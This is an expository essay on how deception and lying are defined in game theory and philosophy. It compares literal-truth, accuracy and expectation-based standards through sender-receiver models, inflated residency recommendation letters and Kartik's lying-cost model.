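# Defining deception by what the listener expects or by a fixed standard of truth, and how the choice changes judgements of honesty

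## Messages, beliefs and equilibrium: what the definitions are built from

In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), the economist Joel Sobel defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and deception as leaving an audience with incorrect beliefs. A speaker can therefore deceive with a true sentence or a gesture. Most people who write on the subject accept some version of this distinction, but they disagree about how to judge a speaker. Some compare what she says with the truth, which doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, while others compare what she does with what her listener expected. The same sentence can be honest by one of these standards and dishonest by the other.

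Letters of recommendation illustrate the disagreement. In the United States, students who want to train in emergency medicine send a standardized letter whose writer ranks them against their peers. Love, Deiorio and colleagues (2013), in *Characterization of the Council of Emergency Medicine Residency Directors' standardized letter*, examined letters from the 2011–12 season and found that writers had put 234 of 583 students, or 40.1%, in the "top 10%". For the newer form, Bord, Karl and colleagues (2025), in *eSLOE 2.0*, counted 20.5% in the top tenth across 11,789 letters. That form has writers estimate a student's place on their own rank list, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

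Readers of residency recommendation letters know that the praise is inflated and correct for it. In the commentary *Choosing the Right Resident*, Coates (2019) wrote, "'Good' is bad. 'Solid' is worse." *Attitudes towards and impact of letters of recommendation for anesthesiology residency applicants* (Jn Pierre, Weber and Abramowicz, 2021) found that the readers surveyed treated "I recommend" without a superlative as a red flag.

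Suppose a writer ticks "top 10%" for a student she would place in the top third, knowing that her reader will discount the claim. Some people would call her dishonest because she wrote something she knew to be false. Others would point out that the reader ended up with roughly the right opinion of the student, and that an accurate tick would have misled him because he would have discounted that too.

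Philosophers have discussed cases that support both answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) discusses a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", meaning only that she would rather not see him, and treats this as speaking in code. The same entry holds that a lie is still a lie when nobody believes it, and cites Seana Shiffrin's remark that lying can hardly depend on how gullible the listener is. Both judgements are consistent if intention is what matters, because the unsuccessful liar meant to be believed literally and the servant did not. The letter writer falls between these cases, since she does not expect an experienced reader to take her literally but might not mind if a newcomer did.

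There are also newcomers to the code. Pianello, Abouezzi and colleagues (2024), in *Do Program Directors of Anesthesiology Residency Programs Interpret Narrative Letters of Recommendation*, sent five letters by a single author to program directors, ten of whom replied. Their ratings followed the author's intentions fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.80), but only 48% matched exactly. Six of nine readers took the "very good" letter for an "excellent" one, and three of nine took the "problematic" letter for "very good". The sample is tiny, but the thirteen neurology program directors whom Stone, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Education Research* also complained that the code varies from school to school, and one worried that a writer who had never heard of it could harm a student by accident. "Every reader expects it" is therefore an approximation, though in a formal model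 one can assume it is exactly true and work out what follows.

### The used-car game

The standard model is the sender-receiver game. The sender knows a fact, called the state, that the receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, the receiver hears it and acts, and the payoffs to both depend on the action and possibly on the state.

Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, use a small example that can be retold with used cars. A third of the cars are good and the rest are bad. The seller knows which kind she has. The buyer knows only the proportions, so his prior, the probability he gives to "good" before hearing anything, is one third. The seller says "good" or "bad", and the buyer buys or walks away. He loses 1 if he buys a bad car or passes up a good one, and nothing otherwise. If he thinks the car is good with probability p, his expected loss is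 1 − p from buying and p from walking away, so he buys when p is at least one half. (At exactly one half he is indifferent, and we assume he buys.) The seller gets 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise, whatever the car.

What should the buyer think when he hears "good"? That depends on the seller's strategy, her rule for choosing what to say in each state. Suppose she always calls good cars good, and calls half of the bad ones good as well. Out of 300 cars, 100 are good and 200 are bad. She says "good" of all the good ones and of 100 bad ones, so the word covers 200 cars, half of them good. Bayes's rule is this same count in terms of probabilities. Multiply the prior for "good car" by the chance that the seller says "good" of such a car, and divide by the overall chance that she says it:

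(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2

The result is the buyer's posterior, which is his probability, after hearing the message, that the car is good. It is one half after "good", which is just enough for him to buy, and zero after "bad", because the seller never says "bad" of a good car.

More generally, if she calls a share q of the bad cars good, the posterior after "good" is 1/(1 + 2q).

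| Share of bad cars called good | Buyer's belief after "good" | Does he buy? | Share of all cars sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 | yes | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | yes, barely | 2/3 |
| 3/4 | 2/5 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | no | 0 |

The table assumes that the buyer knows q. In that case, the seller does best by exaggerating as much as she can without making the buyer ignore her. The buyer then gains nothing from listening to her. At q = 1/2 he buys two thirds of the cars and half of those are bad, so he makes a mistake on one car in three. If he ignored her and never bought anything, he would miss the good cars, which are also one in three.

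His beliefs also average out to the prior of one third, since his belief is one half two thirds of the time and zero the rest of the time. This holds for any strategy, as long as the buyer applies Bayes's rule to the seller's actual strategy. She therefore cannot make him too optimistic about her cars in general, even though she can make him too optimistic about particular bad ones.

### Equilibrium, babbling and full revelation

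So far the seller simply has a habit. In an equilibrium the habit also has to pay. The version that Sobel and most of this literature use, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, has three requirements: the seller cannot gain by saying something else, the buyer cannot gain by acting differently given what he believes, and his beliefs follow by Bayes's rule from her actual strategy. (For a word she never uses, the rule would divide by zero, so the modeller has to stipulate what the buyer would think on hearing it.)

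If a seller describes every car truthfully and the buyer believes her, he makes no mistakes. This is full revelation, and it is not an equilibrium when lying carries no penalty. When the car is bad, saying "bad" earns her 0 and saying "good" earns her 1, so she says "good". Calling only half the bad cars good is not an equilibrium either, because whenever that strategy has her say "bad", saying "good" would have made a sale.

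Babbling is still an equilibrium. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a babbling equilibrium as one where the sender's strategy does not depend on what she knows and the receiver's does not depend on what he hears. For example, suppose the seller says "good" of everything. The buyer learns nothing, so his belief stays at one third and he doesn't buy. He has no reason to listen, and because he isn't listening, she has no reason to say anything different.

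With these payoffs, the seller's words cannot change what the buyer does. If some word led to a sale, she would use only words that lead to sales, whatever the car. But his beliefs must average one third across those words, so at least one of them must leave him below one half, and he would not buy on hearing it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) shows more generally that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, and that no equilibrium is informative when the sender always wants the same action.

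Full revelation requires changing the game, either by aligning the two parties' interests or by penalising the seller for misleading the buyer. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) gives an example of aligned interests, in which Sally, a job applicant, knows whether her ability is high or low. If a demanding job would make her miserable when her ability is low, she has no reason to exaggerate and can tell the employer the truth. A car seller who had to take back every bad car at a loss would be in the same position. The penalty for misleading the buyer could be a fine or a bad conscience. If the penalty for passing off a bad car as good is 1, it cancels the seller's gain from the sale, and she may as well be truthful. Eilat and Neeman include a penalty of this kind in their model, and a large enough one can even hold the seller to calling exactly half the bad cars good.

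### What a word says and what it conveys

In the car game, "good" has two meanings. Its accepted meaning, by common convention, is that the car is good. Sobel models accepted meanings by assuming that for every set of states there is a message that everyone understands as "the state is in this set". He does not require the sender to use the message that way, or the receiver to interpret it that way. The second meaning is what the word conveys given how this seller uses it, which can be calculated with Bayes's rule. When the seller who calls half her bad cars good uses the word, it conveys an even chance that the car is good.

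A message's accepted meaning can differ completely from what the listener learns from it in equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin point out that Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided the employer understands her. She could even say "my ability is low" when it is high and the reverse when it is low, and still end up in the right job. They compare this to an American visiting Greece, where "ne" means yes. Sobel proves that if you swap the words in any equilibrium of a game of free talk, and the receiver adjusts his reading to match, the result is again an equilibrium. The game alone therefore does not determine a word's accepted meaning, which has to come from the language outside it.

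People do not approach words this freely. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to expect babbling between people who share a language and have no reason to mislead each other. They argue that listeners start from the usual meaning of a message and then consider why the speaker would want them to believe it.

A word's accepted meaning may not stay fixed when people start using it differently. *Game theory, cheap talk and post‐truth politics* (Amadae, 2018) contrasts the views of David Lewis and John Searle on this. Lewis holds that words are signals whose meaning rests on convention, and that speakers are truthful when their interests align with their listeners'. Searle holds that making a statement involves a commitment to its truth, and that liars depend on listeners presuming that commitment. If Searle is right, a word that everyone uses falsely should not keep its old meaning for long. Reference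 letters give this some support. Among program directors, "good" now means something close to "poor", and it is no longer obvious that a writer who calls a poor student "good" says anything false.

The accepted meaning of "top 10%" is harder to change, because the phrase contains a number. It is still the top tenth even if 40% of students get that tick. In that case, if everyone who deserves the tick gets it, the tick conveys about a one-in-four chance of being in the top tenth, assuming the applicants are a fair sample of students, which they may not be.

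### How the listener reads the message, and what to compare his belief with

Suppose the seller calls a bad car good. People often confuse two questions about how this affects the buyer.

The buyer's belief depends partly on how he interprets the word "good". Sobel calls a receiver credulous if he takes messages at their accepted meaning, so a credulous buyer who hears "good" is certain that the car is good. A buyer who knows that the seller calls half her bad cars good raises his belief that the car is good only to one half. Sobel allows that either buyer, or some mixture of the two, might count as a reasonable listener. A buyer who reasons carefully but wrongly believes that the seller always tells the truth also ends up certain.

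The other question is what to compare the buyer's belief with. Suppose he thinks the probability that the car is good is one half, when the car is in fact bad. One comparison is with an accurate belief, which would be zero. Another is with his prior of one third, and by that measure the seller has made his belief somewhat less accurate. A third is with what he would have believed had she said "bad", which is also zero. A fourth is with what he would have believed had she done what he expected, which for a bad car is in effect to toss a coin between saying "good" and saying "bad". If the coin came up "good", one half is the belief he should have reached. If it came up "bad" and she said "good" anyway, his belief is one half higher than it should be.

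How a receiver interprets messages does not settle what standard the receiver's beliefs should be measured against. Eilat and Neeman hold that deception arguably makes sense only relative to what the receiver expects in equilibrium, because nobody can deceive a receiver who does not believe the sender. Sobel agrees with this point about interpretation, since in his model a receiver whose beliefs do not respond to messages cannot be deceived either, but he still measures beliefs by their distance from the truth.

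This gives three standards for judging a speaker. The literal standard compares the accepted meaning of the message with what the sender knows, and ignores the receiver's belief. The accuracy standard measures how far from the truth the message leaves the receiver's belief, compared with a stated baseline. Sobel's baseline is the belief that another available message would have produced. Eilat and Neeman's expectation standard compares the belief that the message produces with the belief that the sender's expected strategy would have produced in that state.

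## Judging a speaker by the literal truth of the words

One can apply the literal standard without knowing what the listener believed. If a dealer has an inspection report describing a cracked engine and advertises the engine as sound, she has lied by this standard, however readers interpret the advertisement. The accuracy and expectation standards both depend on how readers interpret it, so two people who disagree about that can also disagree about whether the dealer was honest.

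Under the literal standard, a liar is also dishonest even if nobody believes her. If only changes in the buyer's belief mattered, the babbling seller who calls all 300 of her cars good would have done nothing wrong, although she knew that 200 of those statements were false. It would be strange if she could defend herself by saying that her reputation was too bad for anyone to believe her.

A speaker can follow the rule of literal truth because she can check a sentence against what she knows before she says it. To follow a rule about the listener's beliefs, she would have to predict how he will take her words. She could easily be wrong, as the program directors who took a "very good" letter for an "excellent" one show.

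### Lies, true messages and the whole truth

Sobel gives the standard an exact form. Write m(S) for the message whose accepted meaning is "the state is in the set S", and suppose the true state is θ. Then:

- m(S) is a lie if θ is not in S.
- m(S) is true if θ is in S.
- m(S) is the whole truth if θ is the only member of S.

Say a student scored 31 out of 50 on an exam. "I scored 40" is a lie, "I scored more than 25" is true, and "I scored 31" is the whole truth. Some people would call "more than 25" a lie of omission, but Sobel counts it as true. A speaker can therefore always avoid lying, because "I scored between 0 and 50" is true whatever the score.

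Sobel calls a strategy honest if the sender says something true in every state, and dishonest if she lies in at least one. The seller who describes every good car correctly but calls half the bad ones good therefore has a dishonest strategy.

Sobel's definition has some odd consequences, such as counting most ironic remarks as lies. It also counts "I support you 1000%" as a lie, if the phrase has an accepted meaning. A message with no accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie. Sobel also leaves out the intention to deceive, which many philosophers include in the definition. In support, he cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether she meant to deceive. All three affected people's answers, but the four stories most often called lies were those in which the speaker believed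 her statement was false.

### Is lying worse than misleading?

By these definitions, a speaker whose sentences are true is not lying, however much she misleads people. Berstler gives an example in *What's the Good of Language?*. Judith tastes her brother Quentin's cake and finds it disgusting. When he asks what she thinks, she says it is the best dessert she has had all week. This is true, because the only other one was a burnt baking experiment, but she knows Quentin will hear a compliment. Berstler thinks most of us feel that "It's delicious" would have been worse. It is hard to say why, since Judith meant her true answer to give Quentin much the same false belief.

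Saul's *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) argues that the feeling that misleading is better than lying is a mistake. As Webber (2023) summarises the argument, liars and misleaders can have the same intentions and produce the same results, and their methods hardly differ, because both use the ordinary rules of conversation to produce a false belief. Saul concludes that, outside some very special contexts, a person who feels the need to deceive might as well lie. Rees's *Better lie!* (2014) goes further and argues that misleading is generally worse. Quentin has to trust Judith's words, and to infer the compliment he also has to trust that she is cooperating with him, so she exploits more of his trust than a liar would.

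Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, defends the common view by comparing what happens when people catch a speaker misleading or lying. If they catch Judith misleading, they will stop relying on her hints, but they can still ask her a direct question and believe the answer. If they catch her lying, they can rely on neither her answers nor her hints, because a hint can be trusted only if the sentence that carries it is sincere. Webber's example is a television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a former British Home Secretary, the same yes-or-no question twelve times in two minutes. Howard never answered it, which made it clear that he had been trying to suggest "no" without saying so. Webber thinks that Howard's refusal to lie may still have made his plain assertions more credible.

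Berstler's defence rests on fairness and does not depend on anyone finding out. Following David Lewis, Berstler holds that words have their meanings because of conventions under which speakers are truthful and listeners trust them. A liar benefits from these conventions without doing her share to maintain them, which is unfair to everyone else who uses the language. Judith kept to the convention of truthfulness, so she was not unfair in this way, whatever else she did wrong. The argument also covers bald-faced lies, where everyone present knows the statement is false.

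Saul seems right about Quentin, who is no better off for having heard a true sentence. But Webber and Berstler are mostly concerned with other people, who may later need information from the speaker or who share her language. If their arguments work, literal truth matters because it protects something speakers hold in common, and we shouldn't expect its importance to match the harm done to a particular listener.

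### Relabelling an equilibrium

When talk is free, a word's accepted meaning doesn't affect anyone's payoff. Sobel shows why this is a problem for the literal standard. Because the players can swap words without disturbing an equilibrium, every equilibrium in which the receiver takes more than one action has a version where the sender's strategy is dishonest but the receiver still takes the same actions in the same states.

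It also works in the other direction in the model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, on which much of this literature builds. In that model, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and always wants the receiver to take a somewhat higher action than the receiver would choose if he knew the number too. Suppose a letter writer knows a student's quality, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The reader wants to estimate it correctly, and the writer wants the reader's estimate to be 0.1 too high.

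She can't credibly report exact figures, because if the reader believed them, she would add 0.1. But she can credibly say whether a student is above or below 0.3. The reader then estimates the midpoint of each group, which is 0.15 for the lower and 0.65 for the upper. For a student at exactly 0.3, she wants an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so she has no preference. She prefers the lower estimate for weaker students and the higher one for stronger students.

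If the writer says "below 0.3" about the lower group and "above 0.3" about the upper, every letter is true, though it leaves out some of what she knows. If she swaps the two phrases and the reader knows it, every letter is a lie, but the reader makes the same estimates as before. Sobel proves that every equilibrium outcome of the Crawford-Sobel model can be produced with truthful messages like those in the first case.

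With free talk, we can't tell how much the receiver learned from whether the sender's words are literally true. Real people may not choose their codes arbitrarily, and Sobel describes a result he obtained with Navin Kartik that allows for this. They assume that senders use higher messages for higher states and that receivers respond to higher messages with higher actions. After they discard strategies that players have no good reason to use, an equilibrium remains in which senders use only the highest messages, so they exaggerate systematically but fool nobody.

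### Kartik's model: when lying has a price

Accepted meaning starts to matter once false claims make the sender worse off. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a lying cost to the Crawford-Sobel model. This cost might come from an audit, the work of falsifying accounts, or an aversion to saying untrue things, and it depends only on the claim and the truth. Kartik mentions that an aversion to lying might also depend on how the listener interprets the claim, but leaves this for later research.

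In his main example, a writer whose student has quality t, who claims r and gets an estimate a, loses

(a − t − b)² + k(r − t)²

Here b is how far above the true value she wants the estimate to be, and k sets how heavily lying is penalised. The penalty depends on the square of the gap between claim and fact, so doubling the gap quadruples the penalty.

Suppose that every writer told the truth and readers believed them. A very small exaggeration would then cost almost nothing, while the estimate would move in the writer's favour. So writers exaggerate, and readers who know this discount what they read. Once readers discount, a writer who stopped exaggerating would make her student look worse than he is. The process settles where claiming a little more would cost a writer as much as it gained her. For all but the better students, Kartik finds that this happens when

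r − t = (b/k)(1 − e^(−kr/b))

A reader who knows the formula can subtract the right-hand side from the claim and recover the student's quality exactly.

The trouble comes at the top, because the scale ends at 1. With b = 1/4 and k = 1, a writer following the formula would already have to claim 1 for a student of about 0.75. In fact the bunching starts earlier, at 0.66. There the writer does equally well by claiming 0.90, from which the reader works out 0.66, or by claiming 1 and letting her student pass for the average of everyone who gets a 1, which is 0.83. Above that point, every writer claims 1. Kartik's formulas give these values:

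| Student's quality | Writer's claim | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

By the literal standard, every letter writer lies except those writing for the worst and the best students. Yet the reader judges the quality of about two thirds of the students exactly right. The reader underestimates the best student, even though his letter is literally true.

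The writer with a 0.5 student doesn't claim 0.5 because the reader would take it to mean 0.28, and her loss would be 0.22. By claiming 0.74 she loses only 0.12, about half of it from the penalty for lying. Her lie only leads the reader to the correct estimate of 0.5, so she would avoid that half of the loss if the reader could see the student's quality for himself.

A smaller penalty for lying makes all this worse. With k at 1/4, writers claim 1 for every student above about 0.28. As k grows very large, claims approach the truth and the group of students rated 1 shrinks toward zero.

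Kartik's model also provides an argument for penalising literal falsehood. When b is 1/4 and lying carries no penalty, the reader learns nothing from the letters in any equilibrium. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, any penalty for lying, however small, makes at least some letters informative, even though almost every writer still lies. This works because the penalty for a given claim is smaller when the claim is closer to the truth, so writers with better students can claim more for the same penalty.

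### Forecasts and miscalibration

Every message in Kartik's main model names an exact state, so a sender can avoid the cost of lying only by revealing everything she knows. In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) let the sender announce a probability instead. For example, the property website Redfin labels a home "hot" if it has at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks of being listed. One hot home that fails to sell doesn't make the label false. Guo and Shmaya therefore judge the sender's whole strategy, and call it calibrated if each probability she announces matches how often the event happens when she announces it.

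In a study of 2,150 homes that Redfin labelled "hot" in Cook County, Illinois, 53.1% had an accepted offer within two weeks. Measuring this didn't require knowing Redfin's secret algorithm or what buyers thought "hot" meant, which illustrates the literal standard's main advantage.

In their model, miscalibration is the average distance between the probabilities that the sender announces and the actual ones, and her penalty is λ times that amount. In the used-car game, the seller can announce "50%" for all the good cars and half of the bad ones, and "0%" for the rest. Half of the cars in the "50%" group are good, so she is calibrated and has no penalty. If she moves bad cars amounting to another 1% of her stock into that group, and the buyer always buys on hearing "50%", she sells 1% more of her stock and her miscalibration rises by half a percentage point. When λ is at least 2, she gains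 nothing by doing this, so the buyer can take "50%" at face value and always buy, and she sells two thirds of her cars. When λ is below 2, he has to reduce her gain from adding bad cars by buying only with probability λ/2.

Under a heavy penalty, Kartik's sender thus reveals nearly everything, while Guo and Shmaya's sender reveals only as much as suits her and describes it accurately.

The seller knows which cars in the "50%" group are bad, so it is unclear whether she is telling the truth. Sobel is unsure whether to call probabilistic statements lies at all. He would want to call a forecast of a 5% chance of rain a lie if we knew that the forecaster's information put the chance at 95%, though he thinks it may be difficult to document what the forecaster knew. One could extend his definition by comparing the announced probability with the sender's own. A seller who says "50%" of a car she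 knows to be bad would then be lying, yet by Guo and Shmaya's measure she is perfectly calibrated. Literal truth is therefore less definite for claims about chances, because one has to decide whether to judge the single statement or the whole record.

Exaggeration can persist here too. Guo and Shmaya construct an example in which the sender overstates the probability and the receiver correctly discounts it, and the same thing can happen with the cars. If λ is 1, in one equilibrium the seller announces "100%" for the group in which only half the cars are good, and the buyer knows this and buys anyway. The seller sells two thirds of her cars and loses a third to miscalibration costs, which leaves her with one third, the same as she would get from announcing "50%" for that group and selling half the time.

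### A slight preference for honest words

In *Language, meaning and games*, Demichelis and Weibull (2008) studied players who care about literal honesty only as a tie-breaker. These players never give up any payoff to avoid lying, but when two courses of action have the same payoff, they choose the more honest one.

They apply this to a game that the game theorist Robert Aumann discussed. Two players each choose c or d. If both choose c they get 9 each, and if both choose d they get 7 each. If they differ, the one who chose c gets 0 and the other gets 8. Before choosing, the players tell each other what they will choose. Aumann pointed out that each player wants the other to choose c whatever he plans to do himself, so his promise to play c is no evidence that he will.

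Demichelis and Weibull assume that the language has a precise message for each action and one that commits the speaker to nothing. They prove that only the best outcome is evolutionarily stable in this game and in a broad class of similar coordination games. If a population settles on anything worse, small groups with a different habit can enter and do better than everyone else.

The proof depends on messages that nobody sends. If everyone plays d, the tie-breaker guarantees that at least one message goes unused. Since nobody hears it, people's reactions to it can change without affecting their payoffs, and may drift until nobody punishes it. A few newcomers can then use the message to recognise each other. They play c together and get 9, and they lose nothing when they meet anyone else.

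Players can still lie in such a world. Demichelis and Weibull describe two friends who jokingly agree to meet at the bad restaurant, each understanding that the other will go to the good one. If either told the truth, the other would be confused and might go to the bad restaurant, so they both keep lying.

A weak preference for literal honesty is enough to produce this result, but only if players use it strictly to break ties, as Heller (2014) shows in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, a comment on the paper. If players instead weigh a small cost of lying against their other payoffs, as in Kartik's model, bad outcomes can be stable again. Heller adds that a tie-breaking dislike of words that are hard to pronounce would lead to the same efficient outcome. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that honesty in particular does any good, and Kartik's model is better evidence.

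### Exaggeration that misinforms nobody

Kartik's model illustrates the main objection to the literal standard. A writer who claims 0.74 for a 0.5 student has lied, but her reader infers exactly 0.5. If she followed the standard and claimed 0.5, he would infer 0.28. She would be telling the truth, but both her student and her reader would be worse off. Sobel accepts this description and classes inflated claims that listeners fully anticipate and discount, sometimes called puffery, as lies that do not deceive.

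One could reply that nobody is lying, because "0.74" has come to mean 0.5, much as "good" has changed its meaning in reference letters. But the best reason for having a literal standard was that one could apply it without asking what listeners think, and that is no longer possible if accepted meaning follows what listeners have come to expect.

A better reply leaves the meanings alone and considers the harm to everyone besides this one reader. When exaggeration is the habit, writers bear the burden of lying but gain nothing from it, and any writer who speaks plainly is at a disadvantage. Information is also lost at the top of the scale, because a reader cannot tell a 0.7 student from a 0.95 student when both have a 1. Readers of the emergency-medicine letters had the same problem when 40% of students were in the "top 10%". Each writer who exaggerates helps to keep the habit going and so makes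 the scale she relies on less informative, which is close to the unfairness that Berstler finds in lying.

This is a good reason to enforce literal truth on all writers at once, but a much weaker reason for one writer alone to claim 0.5 for a 0.5 student while her reader still discounts everything he reads. If the penalty for lying in Kartik's example rises from k = 1 to k = 4, the writer with a 0.5 student claims 0.56 instead of 0.74, and only students above about 0.90 remain indistinguishable.

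## Judging a speaker by how far the listener's belief lies from the truth

Kartik's letter writer does better by the accuracy standard if she claims 0.74 for a student whose true value is 0.5 than if she tells the truth, because her reader discounts what he reads. To apply the standard more widely, we need a way to compare two partly wrong beliefs, and we need to decide how accurate a belief the speaker owes her listener.

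Sobel decides whether a message is deceptive by comparing the listener's belief with the belief that another message would have produced. He thinks it would be too broad to call a message deceptive whenever it leaves the listener unsure of the true state, because listeners stay unsure in most interesting situations. Requiring the listener to rule out the true state completely would be too narrow, because only a very naive listener would do that.

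### Sobel's definition

Write μ(θ | m) for the probability that the listener gives to state θ after hearing message m, and let θ be the true state. By Sobel's definition, m is deceptive if there is another message n, after which the listener would have given the truth some chance, such that

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

Here p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that gives the true state zero probability. The dot means that the equation holds for every state. The listener's belief is the one n would have produced, mixed with some pure error.

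Take the seller who calls all her good cars and half her bad ones good. When she calls a bad car good, the buyer gives it an even chance of being good. If she had called it bad, he would have been certain that it was bad. His belief is an equal mixture of that certainty and the false certainty that the car is good, so p is 1/2 and she has deceived him.

When she calls a good car "good", the buyer is just as unsure, but she hasn't deceived him. Her only other option was to say "bad", which would have made him rule out the truth.

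Equivalently, a message is deceptive compared with n if it changes the listener's belief but does not raise the odds of the true state against any false one.

Sobel also defines strong deception, which turns the mixture around:

μ(· | n) = p μ(· | m) + (1 − p) I(· | θ)

I(· | θ) is certainty that the state is θ. A message is strongly deceptive if another message, n, would have given the listener a mixture of his present belief and this certainty. The seller's "good" is strongly deceptive when the car is bad, because "bad" would have revealed the whole truth, which corresponds to p = 0. When there are only two states, every deceptive message is also strongly deceptive. With three or more, strong deception is much rarer, because n has to raise the probability of the true state without changing the relative probabilities of the false ones.

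Neither formula includes anyone's payoff, so a doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis to spare her patient pain has deceived him by this definition, even if he is better off.

### Deceiving someone who knows your strategy

The accuracy standard depends partly on the listener, because his interpretation of a message determines his belief, but it judges that belief against the true state. A credulous reader of the 0.74 letter would overrate the student, so the letter deceives him but not his experienced colleague. Once we know what each reader believes, we compare it with the student's real quality and ignore what he expected the writer to do. Eilat and Neeman call this standard exogenous, which is right about the true state but not about the listener's interpretation.

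A speaker can therefore deceive a listener who understands her strategy perfectly. Sobel illustrates this with a model by Kristóf Madarász, retold here with cars. Suppose half the cars are good. The seller gains 1 whenever she says "good", but pays a penalty of 4.5 if the buyer inspects the car and finds it is bad. The buyer estimates the car's quality, which is 1 if good and 0 if bad, and loses the square of his error. He can learn the quality by inspecting the car, at a cost that only he knows and that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

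In equilibrium, the seller calls half of the bad cars good. When the buyer hears "good", he therefore believes the car is good with probability 2/3, and the expected squared error of his best guess is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. He inspects when it costs him less than that, which happens two times in nine, so the seller's expected penalty for lying is 2/9 × 4.5 = 1. This equals her gain from lying, so she has no reason to lie more or less often. Although the buyer knows all of this, whenever she lies and he doesn't inspect, his belief is further from the truth than if she had said "bad".

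Some economists would say that the seller hasn't deceived him. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whom Sobel quotes, count a belief as false only if it doesn't fit the speaker's actual strategy, so in their view nobody deceives anybody in equilibrium. Sobel grants that a rational listener is not deceived "on average". But such a listener knows that the speaker will sometimes mislead him, and he can only prevent it by not listening at all, which would leave him worse off.

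That defence would work, since a message that doesn't affect his belief can't deceive him. A speaker with a finite number of messages can always avoid deception by choosing the one after which her listener gives the truth the highest probability. No other message could then serve as n, because p is less than 1, so n would have to give the truth a higher probability than the chosen message does. Sobel regards both properties as essential to any notion of deception.

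### The prior or the best available message

A reader's comment on the blog post *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* gives an example in which the choice of baseline matters a lot. Someone is searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west of him. He meets a witness who knows where it is. Two thirds of witnesses want to help and tell the truth, and the other third want to hinder him and point the opposite way. The searcher knows these proportions.

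The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The searcher works out that the object is in the south with probability 2/3 and in the north with probability 1/3.

| | North (true) | South | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| After "south" | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| After "north" | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

After hearing "south", the searcher gives the truth a higher probability than he did before, but he also walks directly away from the object, so it would be odd to say that the witness has informed him. By Sobel's definition she has deceived him, because she could have said "north", which would have raised the probability he gives the truth to 2/3. The deception is also strong, because his belief after "south" is an equal mixture of the belief he would have held after "north" and certainty that the object is in the south.

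The odd result depends partly on the prior and partly on looking only at the probability the searcher gives to the truth. If we measure distance by angle instead, the directions he has in mind are on average 90 degrees off before he asks and 120 degrees off after he hears "south". By that measure, the witness has made the searcher's belief worse even compared with the prior. Sobel suggests that a measure of this kind may suit cases where some errors are nearer the truth than others.

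Sobel has other reasons for rejecting the prior as a baseline. Outside equilibrium, a listener's belief might become less accurate than his prior whatever the speaker says. She would then count as deceiving him and have no way to avoid it. The two baselines also disagree about half-truths. If a student who scored 31 out of 50 says "more than 25", she has given the listener some information, so she has not deceived him by the prior baseline. By Sobel's definition, she has deceived him if he would have believed "31".

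That seems harsh, and the definition is harsher in other cases, such as Sobel's example of workers who could prove their high ability with an expensive signal but prefer not to pay for it. By his definition, a worker who skips a costly degree has deceived her employer into underrating her. One could treat very expensive messages as unavailable, but then someone has to decide how much a speaker must spend to be understood.

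The best available message may also be one that nobody sends. Suppose every letter writer uses the same stock phrase, and the reader estimates 0.5 for every student. If the reader would take some unused phrase to mean "exactly 0.5", then a writer whose student really is 0.5 deceives him by using the stock phrase, even though the reader would estimate 0.5 either way. We could not learn how he would interpret the unused phrase by observing how people write and read letters, because nobody uses it.

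*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models a sender whose deception cost grows with the squared gap between the receiver's estimate and her own. The model doesn't compare messages, so she incurs this cost even if nothing she could have said would have closed the gap, for example because the receiver ignores her. This definition lacks one of the properties that Sobel considers essential, but it makes the cost easy to calculate.

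The model also penalises the sender for departing from literal language, which is itself imperfect. A literally accurate CV, for example, reflects a candidate's ability plus some luck in her grades. Suppose ability and luck both have a variance of 1, the candidate knows her ability exactly, and the weight on the lying penalty is 1. With no deception penalty, she exaggerates by 0.5 on average, and the reader's remaining uncertainty about her ability has a variance of 0.5. If the weight on the deception penalty rises to 1.5, her average exaggeration rises to 0.67, but she also halves the influence of luck relative to ability, and the reader's remaining variance falls to 0.2. A higher deception penalty therefore makes the reader's beliefs more accurate even though the CV is less literally true, while a higher lying penalty has the opposite effect.

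### Which listeners a worse belief harms

Sobel distinguishes deception from damage. A message damages the listener if another available message would have led him to do something better for himself in the true state. The letter writer who can credibly say only "above 0.3" or "below 0.3" can damage the reader without deceiving him. When the student's quality is 0.35, the writer truthfully says "above 0.3", and the reader estimates 0.65, which is 0.30 too high. Had she said "below 0.3", he would have estimated 0.15, only 0.20 too low. Her letter damages him, but it isn't deceptive, because "below 0.3" would have made him rule out the student's true quality.

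The letters still help the reader, reducing his average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. Similarly, if we score the searcher 1 for walking towards the object, 1/2 for going sideways and 0 for walking away, he averages 2/3 by following witnesses and 1/2 by ignoring them.

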